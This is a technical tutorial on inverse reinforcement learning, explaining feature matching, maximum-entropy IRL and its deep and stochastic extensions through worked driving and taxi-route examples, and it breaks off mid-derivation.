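# Inferring human intent from demonstrations with maximum-entropy and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

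## The problem: from observed behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of their actions. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, or to each combination of situation and action, according to how desirable it is to the person acting. Roboticists use IRL for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify, and others use it to predict where drivers and pedestrians will go next. Economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two traditions and find the same obstacles in both. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the problem.

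### A driver crossing a town

Suppose a woman drives across town to work each morning, and a device in her car records every trip. She is the *demonstrator*, the person or system whose behaviour is recorded. Many papers use the term "expert", though the demonstrator need not be one. The usual terms for describing her trips come from the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a standard model of sequential decisions.

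The *state* $s$ is everything about her situation that affects what can happen next, which here means the junction she has reached and the street she came in by. An *action* $a$ is something she can do there, such as turning left or going straight on. The *dynamics* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Most turns lead to the next junction with certainty, but the barrier at a level crossing may come down, so one action can have several possible results. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If something from earlier in the trip matters, such as how much fuel she has burnt, the state has to include it.

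A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state; at the station junction, say, she turns left two mornings in three. A *trajectory* $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ is the sequence of states and actions on one trip, and a trajectory from the demonstrator is a *demonstration*. Its probability is a product of two kinds of factor:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\,\Big[\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]\,\Big[\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

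The $\pi$ terms are the driver's choices and the $P$ terms are the town's accidents. Only the choices carry information about what she wants.

The *reward* $r(s, a)$ scores each step. Hers might be $-1$ for every minute on the road, with a further penalty for each turn. The *discount* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. For a trip with a definite end, $\gamma = 1$ will do. Adding up the discounted rewards gives the *return*, and the expected return of a policy is

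$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts with a reward and searches, usually by trial and error, for a policy with a high expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as taking a Markov decision process (MDP) whose reward is missing, together with a set of the demonstrator's trajectories, and finding the reward that best explains those trajectories. Researchers have proposed several meanings for "best explains", and the choice among them accounts for much of the difference between IRL methods.

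A reward function can be hard to write down, even for someone who performs the task well. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of motorway driving. A good driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to keep changing lanes. Abbeel and Ng write that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could put exact weights on these factors. Engineers in the same position often adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

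### Copying the actions instead

A simpler way to use the recordings is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a predictor by ordinary supervised learning to map each recorded state to the action the demonstrator took there. The most basic version picks, from a set of candidate policies, the one that disagrees with the demonstrator on the smallest share of recorded steps. Behavioural cloning involves no reward and does not need the dynamics. A well-known early example is ALVINN, a 1988 driving system from Carnegie Mellon University, whose neural network had a single hidden layer of five units and mapped a coarse camera image to one of a fixed set of actions. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, report that it drove autonomously across North America.

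A clone typically fails when a small mistake takes the car onto a street that the demonstrator never used, where it has no training data to guide it and makes further mistakes. Suppose a task has $H$ steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and the clone errs on a fraction $L$ of the demonstrator's own steps. The classic analysis bounds the clone's loss by $H^2 L$, up to a constant, because there are $H$ chances to go wrong and each mistake can affect up to $H$ steps. With $H = 100$ and one error in a thousand steps, $H^2 L$ is 10 points out of a possible 100.

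This squared growth can sometimes be avoided. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) replaced the count of disagreements with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the clone more when it gave less probability to the action the demonstrator took. For a deterministic demonstrator, and a clone that uses the same rule at every time step, they proved that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to $H$. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even under stable dynamics. It also gives preliminary evidence that richer policies and demonstrations with better coverage can avoid this. Drift is a serious problem, but it has partial remedies, so it does not settle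 the choice between cloning and IRL.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy cloned from demonstrations fits only the dynamics of its training data, while a reward can in principle carry over to other dynamics, such as those of the same town with a bridge closed. This is the usual reason for wanting the reward as well as the behaviour. Some researchers also want the reward for its own sake, as a model of what a person or an animal is trying to achieve.

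### Too many explanations

Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour in 1964, for linear systems with quadratic costs, and control engineers still call their branch of the subject inverse optimal control. Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and two years later Andrew Ng and Russell stated the problem for MDPs and showed that it is underdetermined. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every policy then earns the same return and so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing this first.

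Ruling out the zero reward does not help much. Suppose the driver has two routes to work. Station Road takes 10 minutes and four turns; the ring road takes 13 minutes and one turn. She takes Station Road every day. If a minute costs her $a$ and a turn costs her $b$, her choice is optimal whenever

$$10a + 4b \le 13a + b, \quad\text{that is, whenever } b \le a.$$

So she may not mind turns at all ($a = 1$, $b = 0$), or she may dislike a turn almost as much as a minute's driving ($a = 1$, $b = 0.9$). She may even enjoy turning. Another year of the same recordings would not separate these possibilities, but they can lead to different choices on a new road. Suppose the council opens a bypass that takes 12 minutes and one turn. The first driver stays on Station Road, where her weighted total of minutes and turns is 10 rather than 12. The second switches, because the bypass lowers her total from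 13.6 to 12.9.

Ng and Russell responded by preferring a reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rule selects a reward, but the data are not evidence that it is the right one, because the driver may well have been close to indifferent.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng changed the aim. They set aside the recovery of the true reward and asked for a policy that does as well as the demonstrator's under that reward, whatever it is. This turns out to be possible if the reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, called *features*. Write $\phi(s, a)$ for the vector of features at each step (here minutes and turns) and $\theta$ for the unknown weights, so that $r(s, a) = \theta^\top \phi(s, a)$. The *feature expectations* $\mu(\pi)$ of a policy are the average discounted totals of those features along its trajectories. If $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's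 policy and some other policy $\pi$ has the same feature expectations, then

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \theta^\top \phi(s_t, a_t)\Big] = \theta^\top \mu(\pi)$$
$$\phantom{G(\pi)} = \theta^\top \mu(\pi_E) = G(\pi_E).$$

The weights factor out of the expectation because the reward is linear in the features, and we don't need to know their values. An approximate match is also enough. If $\theta$ has length at most 1 and the two vectors of feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of each other, the returns differ by at most $\epsilon$.

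Suppose the driver now takes Station Road two mornings in three and the ring road on the third. Her averages are 11 minutes and three turns. An imitator who always takes the canal route, which has three turns and takes exactly 11 minutes, matches these averages without using either of her roads. If the reward is $-1$ per minute and $-0.5$ per turn, both drivers average a return of $-12.5$; if it is $-2$ per turn instead, both average $-17$. The imitator does as well as she does by her own standards, but someone watching the imitator would learn little about how she drives.

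Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a policy by alternating two steps. It first computes the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy collected so far by the largest margin. It then solves an ordinary RL problem with those weights and adds the resulting policy to the collection. Once the largest margin has fallen to $\epsilon$, some mixture of the collected policies comes within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's feature expectations. The mixture picks one policy at random at the start of each trip.

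In practice those expectations are themselves estimates from a finite number of trips. For $k$ features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, Abbeel and Ng prove that

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough. With two features, $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1,750 trips. With 64 features, the number in one of their simulated grid worlds, it gives about 100,000. These are worst-case figures, sufficient rather than necessary.

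The guarantee depends heavily on the choice of features. If the driver also cares about the view and no feature measures it, the imitator can do worse than the driver, by an amount that grows with how much the view matters. Abbeel and Ng also acknowledge that their algorithm may never find the true reward, since the guarantee depends only on matching the driver's feature expectations. That may not matter to someone who just wants a car that drives well, but it leaves open what the driver cares about, because many settings of the weights can lead to the same feature expectations. The maximum-entropy method, introduced a few years later, adds a principle for choosing among them.

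### Potential shaping

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies as it was. A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let $\Phi$ be minus the number of kilometres left to the office, with $\gamma = 1$. Each kilometre towards the office then earns a bonus of 1, and each kilometre away from it brings a penalty of 1. This changes the rewards but not the best route. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the best policy stays the same for every choice of $\Phi$. They also proved that, unless one knows more about the MDP, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling may alter the best policy.

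If the reward table lists rewards only by state and action, $\Phi(s')$ has to be averaged over the possible next states, which makes the rewards in the table depend on the town's dynamics. Rawat and Rust point out that two rewards related in this way can lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change.

Other differences between rewards change the optimal policy, though perhaps only in places the demonstrator never went. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these from scaling and shaping, which we can ignore when only the optimal policy matters. If the driver never goes near the river, her recordings fit both a reward under which she hates the riverside and one under which she only finds it slow.

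### The task in order

Someone who sets out to infer a reward has five things to do.

1. Gather demonstrations, with the state and the action at every step. The actions can be missing: when a person guides a robot's arm by hand, as Osa and colleagues note, the recording often lacks the motor commands. Variety can be worth more than volume. Villin and colleagues chose which dynamics to demonstrate under as they went along, and learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that the methods they compared it with needed.

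2. Choose the features and a model of choice. The features limit what the reward can express, so a model without tolls cannot discover that the driver avoids them. The choice model says how likely she is to take each option given her reward. A strict optimiser would never take a worse route, and real drivers do, so most current methods make better options likelier without making them certain.

3. Fit the reward, by adjusting $\theta$ (or the parameters of a neural network) until the behaviour it implies resembles the demonstrations.

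4. Ask what the data leave undetermined. Some differences between rewards make no difference to behaviour under the dynamics of the demonstrations, and no quantity of further demonstrations under those dynamics will reveal them.

5. Test the result. Comparing the learned numbers with the true ones is of little use, since different numbers can produce the same behaviour. Counting matching actions can mislead as well, because one wrong turn may matter more than fifty right ones. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring how much return, by the true reward, the learned policy gives up relative to the demonstrator's. That requires knowing the true reward, which is possible in a simulation and not with the driver.

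## Fitting a reward by maximum entropy

Many different habits share the same average minutes and turns. The driver who took Station Road (10 minutes, four turns) twice as often as the ring road (13 minutes, one turn) averaged 11 minutes and three turns, the same as her imitator on the canal route. Any mixture of their two habits would also match. *Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* (MaxEnt IRL) chooses one distribution over routes from all those that match these averages, and produces a reward along with it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and tried it on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Its formulas are still a standard starting point, for instance in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

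### The most even distribution that fits

The *entropy* of a distribution $p$ over trajectories is

$$H(p) = -\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau).$$

The entropy of a distribution over trajectories is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally likely. Ziebart and colleagues choose the highest-entropy distribution among those that match the average feature values in the demonstrations. They argue that any other choice would favour some trajectories over others without support from the features.

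For the driver above, the imitator's habit has entropy 0 and her own has 0.64. The highest entropy available is 1.06, with Station Road on 43.6% of mornings, the canal on 34.6% and the ring road on 21.8%. The method chooses this distribution, so it predicts that she takes the canal route on about a third of mornings, although she has never used it, because minutes and turns alone give her no reason to avoid it.

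The general solution takes a few lines. Suppose that the dynamics are deterministic, so that each action has one certain result (the next section drops this assumption), and that trips have a definite end, so that $\gamma = 1$. Write $\phi(\tau)$ for the feature totals along a trajectory and $\hat\mu$ for their average over the demonstrations. The task is to maximise $H(p)$ subject to $\sum_\tau p(\tau)\phi(\tau) = \hat\mu$ and $\sum_\tau p(\tau) = 1$. The standard technique attaches a number, a *Lagrange multiplier*, to each constraint. With a vector $\theta$ for the features and a single number $\lambda$ for the total probability, this gives

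$$\mathcal{L} = H(p) + \theta^\top\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau)\phi(\tau) - \hat\mu\Big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_\tau p(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ is zero:

$$-\log p(\tau) - 1 + \theta^\top\phi(\tau) + \lambda = 0.$$

So $\log p(\tau)$ equals $\theta^\top\phi(\tau)$ plus a constant that is the same for every trajectory. Choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives

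$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top\phi(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'}\exp(\theta^\top\phi(\tau')).$$

The multipliers act as reward weights, since $\theta^\top\phi(\tau)$ is the return of the trajectory when the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. This derivation doesn't establish whether people actually choose this way. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as finding a distribution over reward functions, but its equations, like these, give a single set of weights and a distribution over trajectories.

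### The same answer by maximum likelihood

A statistician might start from the exponential formula and choose the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. For $m$ demonstrations the average log-likelihood is

$$\ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \log P(\tau_i \mid \theta) = \theta^\top\hat\mu - \log Z(\theta).$$

Differentiating $\log Z$ gives $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_\tau \phi(\tau)\exp(\theta^\top\phi(\tau))$, which is the model's own average of the features. Hence

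$$\nabla\ell(\theta) = \hat\mu - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\phi(\tau)],$$

the demonstrated feature expectations minus the predicted ones. If the model makes more turns than the driver does, the gradient lowers the weight on turns. At the maximum the gradient is zero and the averages match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy arrive at the same distribution. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal returns therefore carries over.

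The second derivative of $\ell$ is minus the covariance matrix of the features under the model. Variance is never negative, so $\ell$ never curves upwards. Minimising $-\ell$ is therefore a *convex* problem, in which every local minimum is a global one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues contrast this with rival probabilistic models whose fitting procedures can get stuck in a local optimum, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*.

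Convexity does not guarantee a unique set of weights. On Station Road, the ring road and the canal route, minutes and turns always add up to 14. Adding the same amount to both weights therefore changes every return equally, and dividing by $Z$ cancels the change. These trips show only that a minute lowers the return by 0.23 more than a turn does. Learning the two weights separately would require a choice between routes with different totals.

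### Three routes and a new road

Another driver can reach work by three routes, and a recorder logs 100 trips. Later a fourth route, D, opens.

| Route | Minutes | Left turns | Trips in 100 | Prediction once D opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 60 | 42% |
| B | 8 | 2 | 30 | 21% |
| C | 12 | 1 | 10 | 7% |
| D | 9 | 1 | – | 30% |

Her averages over the 100 trips are 9.6 minutes and 0.7 turns. Start with $\theta = (0, 0)$, which makes the first three routes equally likely and predicts 10 minutes and 1 turn. The first gradient is therefore

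$$(9.6 - 10,\; 0.7 - 1) = (-0.4,\; -0.3),$$

so both weights should fall. A full step to $\theta = (-0.4, -0.3)$ overshoots on minutes. The model now averages 9.30 minutes and 1.09 turns, and the next gradient, $(0.30, -0.39)$, raises the weight on minutes while lowering the weight on turns further. Repeated smaller steps settle at the maximum.

With only three routes and two features, the answer also follows directly. Just one distribution over A, B and C has these averages, namely the observed 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Under the exponential formula, the log of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between two returns:

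$$-2\theta_{\text{min}} + 2\theta_{\text{turn}} = \log\tfrac{30}{60}, \qquad 2\theta_{\text{min}} + \theta_{\text{turn}} = \log\tfrac{10}{60}.$$

The solution is $\theta_{\text{min}} = -0.482$ and $\theta_{\text{turn}} = -0.828$. Dividing the second by the first shows that a left turn lowers this driver's reward about as much as 1.7 minutes of driving.

When D opens, its return is $9 \times (-0.482) - 0.828 = -5.16$, against $-4.82$ for A. The model therefore makes D 0.71 times as likely as A, and dividing by the new total gives the last column of the table. A record of past frequencies has no entry for D, so it gives no prediction for D.

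The prediction depends on having the right list of routes. Suppose that D had been open all along and the driver had never taken it. Fitting the same averages with D on the list gives weights of $-0.337$ and $-0.859$, so a turn becomes equivalent to 2.6 minutes instead of 1.7. The model also puts 27% of her trips on D. This mismatch suggests that D has some drawback, such as a bad surface, that neither feature measures. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route and activity models, warns that leaving out alternatives can bias the estimates, and that analysts rarely know which routes a traveller considered.

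### Adding up over whole routes

A real road network has far too many routes to list, so the sum $Z$ has to be built up in pieces. Let $Z(s)$ be the sum of $\exp(\text{return})$ over all routes from junction $s$ to the destination, with $Z = 1$ at the destination itself. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, then

$$Z(s) = \sum_a \exp(r(s,a))\,Z(s').$$

Working backwards from the destination gives $Z$ for every junction. Its logarithm, $V(s) = \log Z(s)$, is the *soft value* of the junction, and $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$ is the soft value of an action there. The model takes action $a$ with probability

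$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s)).$$

Tran and colleagues show that when these probabilities are multiplied along a route, the intermediate values of $V$ cancel, leaving $\exp(\text{return} - V(s_0))$. This is the same distribution over whole routes as before. A second pass runs forwards from the origin and uses the action probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each street under the model. These expected visits give the predicted features for the gradient.

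Some earlier methods also built a route from choices at each junction, but they valued each turn by the best single route that followed it. Ziebart and colleagues use a small network to show the problem with this. Three equally good routes connect two places. Routes 1 and 2 share a first street and then divide, while route 3 leaves by its own street. The earlier methods give the two first streets equal probability, and then do the same for the two branches of the shared street, so route 3 gets 50% and the others get 25% each. MaxEnt IRL gives each route a third. The soft value of the shared street is higher by $\log 2$ because two good routes continue from it, so two thirds of the trips go that way.

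The distortion can even reverse a ranking. If route 1's return is 0.3 units higher than that of the others, the junction-by-junction model still gives route 3 a higher probability than route 1 (43% to 33%), whereas MaxEnt IRL gives route 1 40% and the others 30% each. Researchers call this distortion *label bias*, a name from work on labelling sequences such as the words in a sentence.

Counting every route separately can also assign too much traffic to routes that are nearly identical. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a car park they pass, most drivers would regard them as one route, and a 50/25/25 split would be nearer the truth. For the same reason, the new road D in the earlier example takes 30% of each existing route's traffic, even if it is only a variant of A. Tran and colleagues describe corrections that transport modellers have developed for overlapping routes, including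 models that allow some routes to be closer substitutes than others.

Loops can make $Z$ infinite even when every loop has a negative reward. Suppose a junction has two side streets that lead straight back to it, each with a reward of $-0.5$. The routes that go round $n$ times contribute a factor of $(2e^{-0.5})^n \approx 1.21^n$, which grows without limit, so the sum diverges. It is finite only if each loop has a reward below $-\log 2 \approx -0.69$. Limiting the length of a trip avoids the problem.

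### The Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers by GPS for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the traces to a road network with over 300,000 segments (the states) and 900,000 transitions between them (the actions), and split the traces into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, they used 7,403 trips for testing and a quarter as many for training.

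The reward had 22 features. Most counted miles by type of road, speed and number of lanes; the others counted transitions, sorted into straight on, left, right, hard left and hard right. The same weights applied to every destination. To save time and limit loops, the researchers normalised over a fixed set of reasonably good paths rather than all possible paths.

They compared five ways of predicting a route from its origin and destination. The time-based model predicts the fastest route. Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route scores higher than the alternatives, by a wider margin the more they differ from it. The action model is the junction-by-junction kind described above, and "action costs" uses the weights that model learned to find the single best-scoring route.

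| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action costs | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The first measure is the share of route distance that the predicted and real routes have in common, averaged over the test trips. The often-quoted figure of nearly 80% is this average, not the share of trips predicted correctly. The second measure is the share of trips where the two routes agree over at least 90% of the distance, which was about half.

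The third measure is the average log of the probability that a model gave to the route actually driven, which only two of the models produce. The paper's table describes the trips used for this measure as withheld, but its text describes them as training trips. The difference of 1.06 means that MaxEnt IRL typically made the real route nearly three times as probable as the action model did. Some of that advantage may come from spreading probability over fewer paths. MaxEnt IRL beat its best rival on distance matched by about one percentage point, which the paper reports as statistically significant. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route rule came from learning any weights at all.

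The published algorithm computes the gradient only approximately, as Ziebart confirmed to Snoswell, Singh and Ye, who demonstrated it in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They wrote an exact version and compared the two on a simulated frozen lake with 16 squares and slippery ice. They measured error as the value lost, under the true reward, by acting on the learned reward, summed over all squares. With 50 demonstrations, the average error was 55 for the exact algorithm and 634 for the original.

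They then trained on 13,551 taxi trips from Porto, Portugal. The exact algorithm predicted routes better than always taking the shortest one, while the 2008 algorithm did much worse than that rule. This result is a good reason to test any code copied from the original listing. It does not show that the Pittsburgh study's figures are wrong, because that study restricted its set of paths. Snoswell and colleagues also advise working with logarithms throughout, because exponentials of long trips' returns can fall outside the range a computer can store. For example, $e^{-800}$ rounds to zero in double precision.

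### Guessing the destination

A model of routes can also be run in reverse, to infer where a driver is going from the first part of a trip. Suppose that a taxi has driven from $A$ to $B$. Write $Z(B \to d)$ for the sum over routes from $B$ to a possible destination $d$, and $P(d)$ for how common that destination is beforehand. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(d \mid A \to B) \propto \frac{Z(B \to d)}{Z(A \to d)}\,P(d).$$

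The ratio is large if reaching $B$ brought the taxi closer to $d$, and small if $B$ was a detour. For example, two destinations might be equally far from $A$ and equally common. If the taxi spends 3 units of cost driving straight towards the first and straight away from the second, the odds favour the first by about $e^6$, or 400 to 1, counting only the best routes.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) tested this on 1,881 withheld taxi trips. One comparison method was Predestination, an existing system that assumes drivers take time-efficient routes across a grid. Another was a *Markov model*, which predicts from the frequencies of past choices. The table gives the average distance in kilometres between the predicted and true destinations. For the comparison methods, it uses the grid sizes that performed best at most stages of the trip.

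| Share of trip observed | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, 10 × 10 grid | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 7.09 | 6.74 |
| Predestination, average of its predictions | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| MaxEnt IRL, most probable destination | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| MaxEnt IRL, average of its predictions | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

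The Predestination row uses an 80 × 80 grid; a 40 × 40 grid did better at the start, with an error of 7.74 km. MaxEnt IRL leads most clearly early in the trip, and Predestination is slightly ahead with 60% and 80% of the trip observed. How the model turns its probabilities into one guess also matters early on. With a tenth of the trip observed, averaging over the possible destinations cuts the error from 11.18 km to 6.70 km. The average may be a place where nobody is going, so it is better suited to reducing distance error than to a navigation device that must name an address.

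The same paper shows that frequency tables quickly run short of data. When Ziebart and colleagues divided the map into smaller destination squares, the Markov model's accuracy at predicting the next turn fell from 85.8% with a single square to 59.3% with four million, because most combinations of junction and destination had never occurred in the recordings. MaxEnt IRL used exact destinations and reached 91.0%, or 93.2% with traffic and time of day added.

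### Which features, and how many trips

Travel time alone rarely explains a driver's routes. Ziebart and colleagues cite an earlier study of 2,517 routes in which only 35% were the fastest, according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose between marked routes under six conditions, such as rush hour and fresh snow, and only six students chose the same route every time. They therefore added live reports of accidents, congestion and closures to the taxi model, and repeated the road features for different times of day and week, so that the weight on motorway miles could differ between rush hour and midnight. Each road segment also got its own feature, to capture anything attractive or unattractive about it that the other features didn't measure.

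With these added features and 80% of the trips for training, the model matched 82.6% of route distance, and 61.0% of trips reached the 90% threshold. The first study matched 78.79% of distance but trained on 20% of the trips, so the larger training set may also explain part of the improvement.

More features need more data, but not in proportion. For features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound says that

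$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trips are enough to estimate all $k$ averages to within $\epsilon$, with probability $1 - \delta$. For 22 features, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 1,360 trips; for 220 features it is about 1,820. The bound concerns each average separately, so it promises less than Abbeel and Ng's bound on the whole vector.

Accurate averages do not guarantee accurate weights. The covariance matrix of the features, which also measures how sharply the likelihood peaks, is a better guide to how accurate the weights are. In the three-route example, 100 independent trips give an estimate that avoiding a left turn is worth 1.7 minutes, with a standard error of about 0.3, so anything from 1.1 to 2.3 minutes is plausible. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trips.

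With limited data the weights can also grow without bound. If the driver had never taken route C, the likelihood would keep rising as both weights fell towards minus infinity, since only then does the probability of C reach zero. *Regularisation* prevents this by subtracting a penalty for large weights from $\ell(\theta)$. Penalising absolute size, with $\sum_j \beta_j|\theta_j|$, is equivalent to letting the average of feature $j$ miss its target by up to $\beta_j$, a result that Ziebart and colleagues take from earlier work by Dudík and Schapire. Poorly measured features should therefore have larger penalties. The companion study instead penalised the squares of the weights, because with enough specialised features the model could memorise its training trips. In either case, the probability that the model gives to withheld trips is a sensible guide to how strong the penalty should be.

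Fitting a reward also requires deciding whose trips to combine. The taxi studies pooled trips from all 25 drivers, which gives more data but yields reward weights for a composite driver. Ziebart and colleagues point out that fitting one person needs only that person's trips, though a small personal sample may predict worse than the pool.

### Neural networks in place of hand-made features

A weighted sum cannot express every preference. Someone may like a street with a few cafés and avoid one with many, and no single weight on the number of cafés can capture that. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network $r_\theta(s)$ that computes the reward of a state from its features. The parameters $\theta$ are now the network's weights, and the gradient becomes

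$$\nabla\ell(\theta) = \sum_s \big(\hat\mu(s) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mu(s)]\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s),$$

where $\hat\mu(s)$ is the average number of visits to state $s$ in the demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mu(s)]$ is the number that the model predicts. States that the model visits too rarely need a higher reward. Backpropagation, the usual way of training a network, works out how each weight should change to provide it. The linear method is the special case of a network with one layer and a single output. With more layers the problem is generally no longer convex, so different starting points can lead to different rewards.

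Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In one grid, every cell was red or blue. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in and around it were blue, negative if five were, and zero otherwise. A linear reward cannot fit this pattern because it cannot rise at four and drop at five. The network learned the pattern accurately, while a method based on Gaussian processes needed more demonstrations because it assumed that similar surroundings have similar rewards.

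But on an easier grid, where rewards depended on the distance to coloured objects, the Gaussian-process method did well with few demonstrations, and the network caught up only as the number grew. Once trained, though, the network computes a reward in the same time regardless of how many demonstrations it was trained on, whereas the Gaussian-process method slows down as the data grow.

The researchers also replaced the prepared features with only a map of which object stood in which cell, so the network's first layers had to learn which nearby objects mattered. With enough demonstrations, its performance approached that of the version with ideal features. *Watch This* (2016) applied the approach to sensor measurements for planning paths through city streets, and *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) used it to learn to dock a boat.

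A learned feature is harder to interpret than a weight on left turns, because no single number in the network sets the penalty for a turn. The main computational burden also remains, since every update still requires a backward and a forward pass over all the states, using known dynamics. This is feasible for a grid or a road map but not for a robot arm with many joints.

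## Fitting a reward when actions have uncertain results

The maximum-entropy formula for trajectories assumes that each action has one certain result. Often it doesn't: a robot's wheels slip, or a level crossing closes just as the driver reaches it. In their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues extended the formula to such cases by multiplying in the probabilities of the transitions:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) \approx \frac{\exp(\theta^\top\phi(\tau))}{Z(\theta)}\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

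"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" calls its formula for the probability of a trajectory under random transitions an approximation, and assumes that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. Where that assumption fails, the formula treats chance outcomes as if the agent had chosen them.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. A safe action pays 1, and a gamble pays +4 or −4 with equal chance. If the reward is simply the payoff, the trajectory model gives these predictions:

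| Trajectory | Chance, given the action | Weight | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | exp(1) = 2.72 | 9.1% |
| Gamble and win | 0.5 | 0.5 · exp(4) = 27.30 | 90.9% |
| Gamble and lose | 0.5 | 0.5 · exp(−4) = 0.01 | 0.03% |

The model predicts the gamble 91% of the time, although the gamble's expected payoff is 0 and the alternative's is 1. It also predicts a win in 91% of all trials, which is impossible, because even an agent that always gambled would win only half the time. A model that compares the expected payoffs gives the gamble a probability of $e^0/(e^0 + e^1)$, or 27%.

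The error comes from the way the formula trades probability against reward. Since $0.5\exp(4) = \exp(4 - \log 2)$, a one-in-two chance lowers the score of the winning trajectory by only 0.69. More generally, as Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains, the model values an action at

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\exp(V(s')),$$

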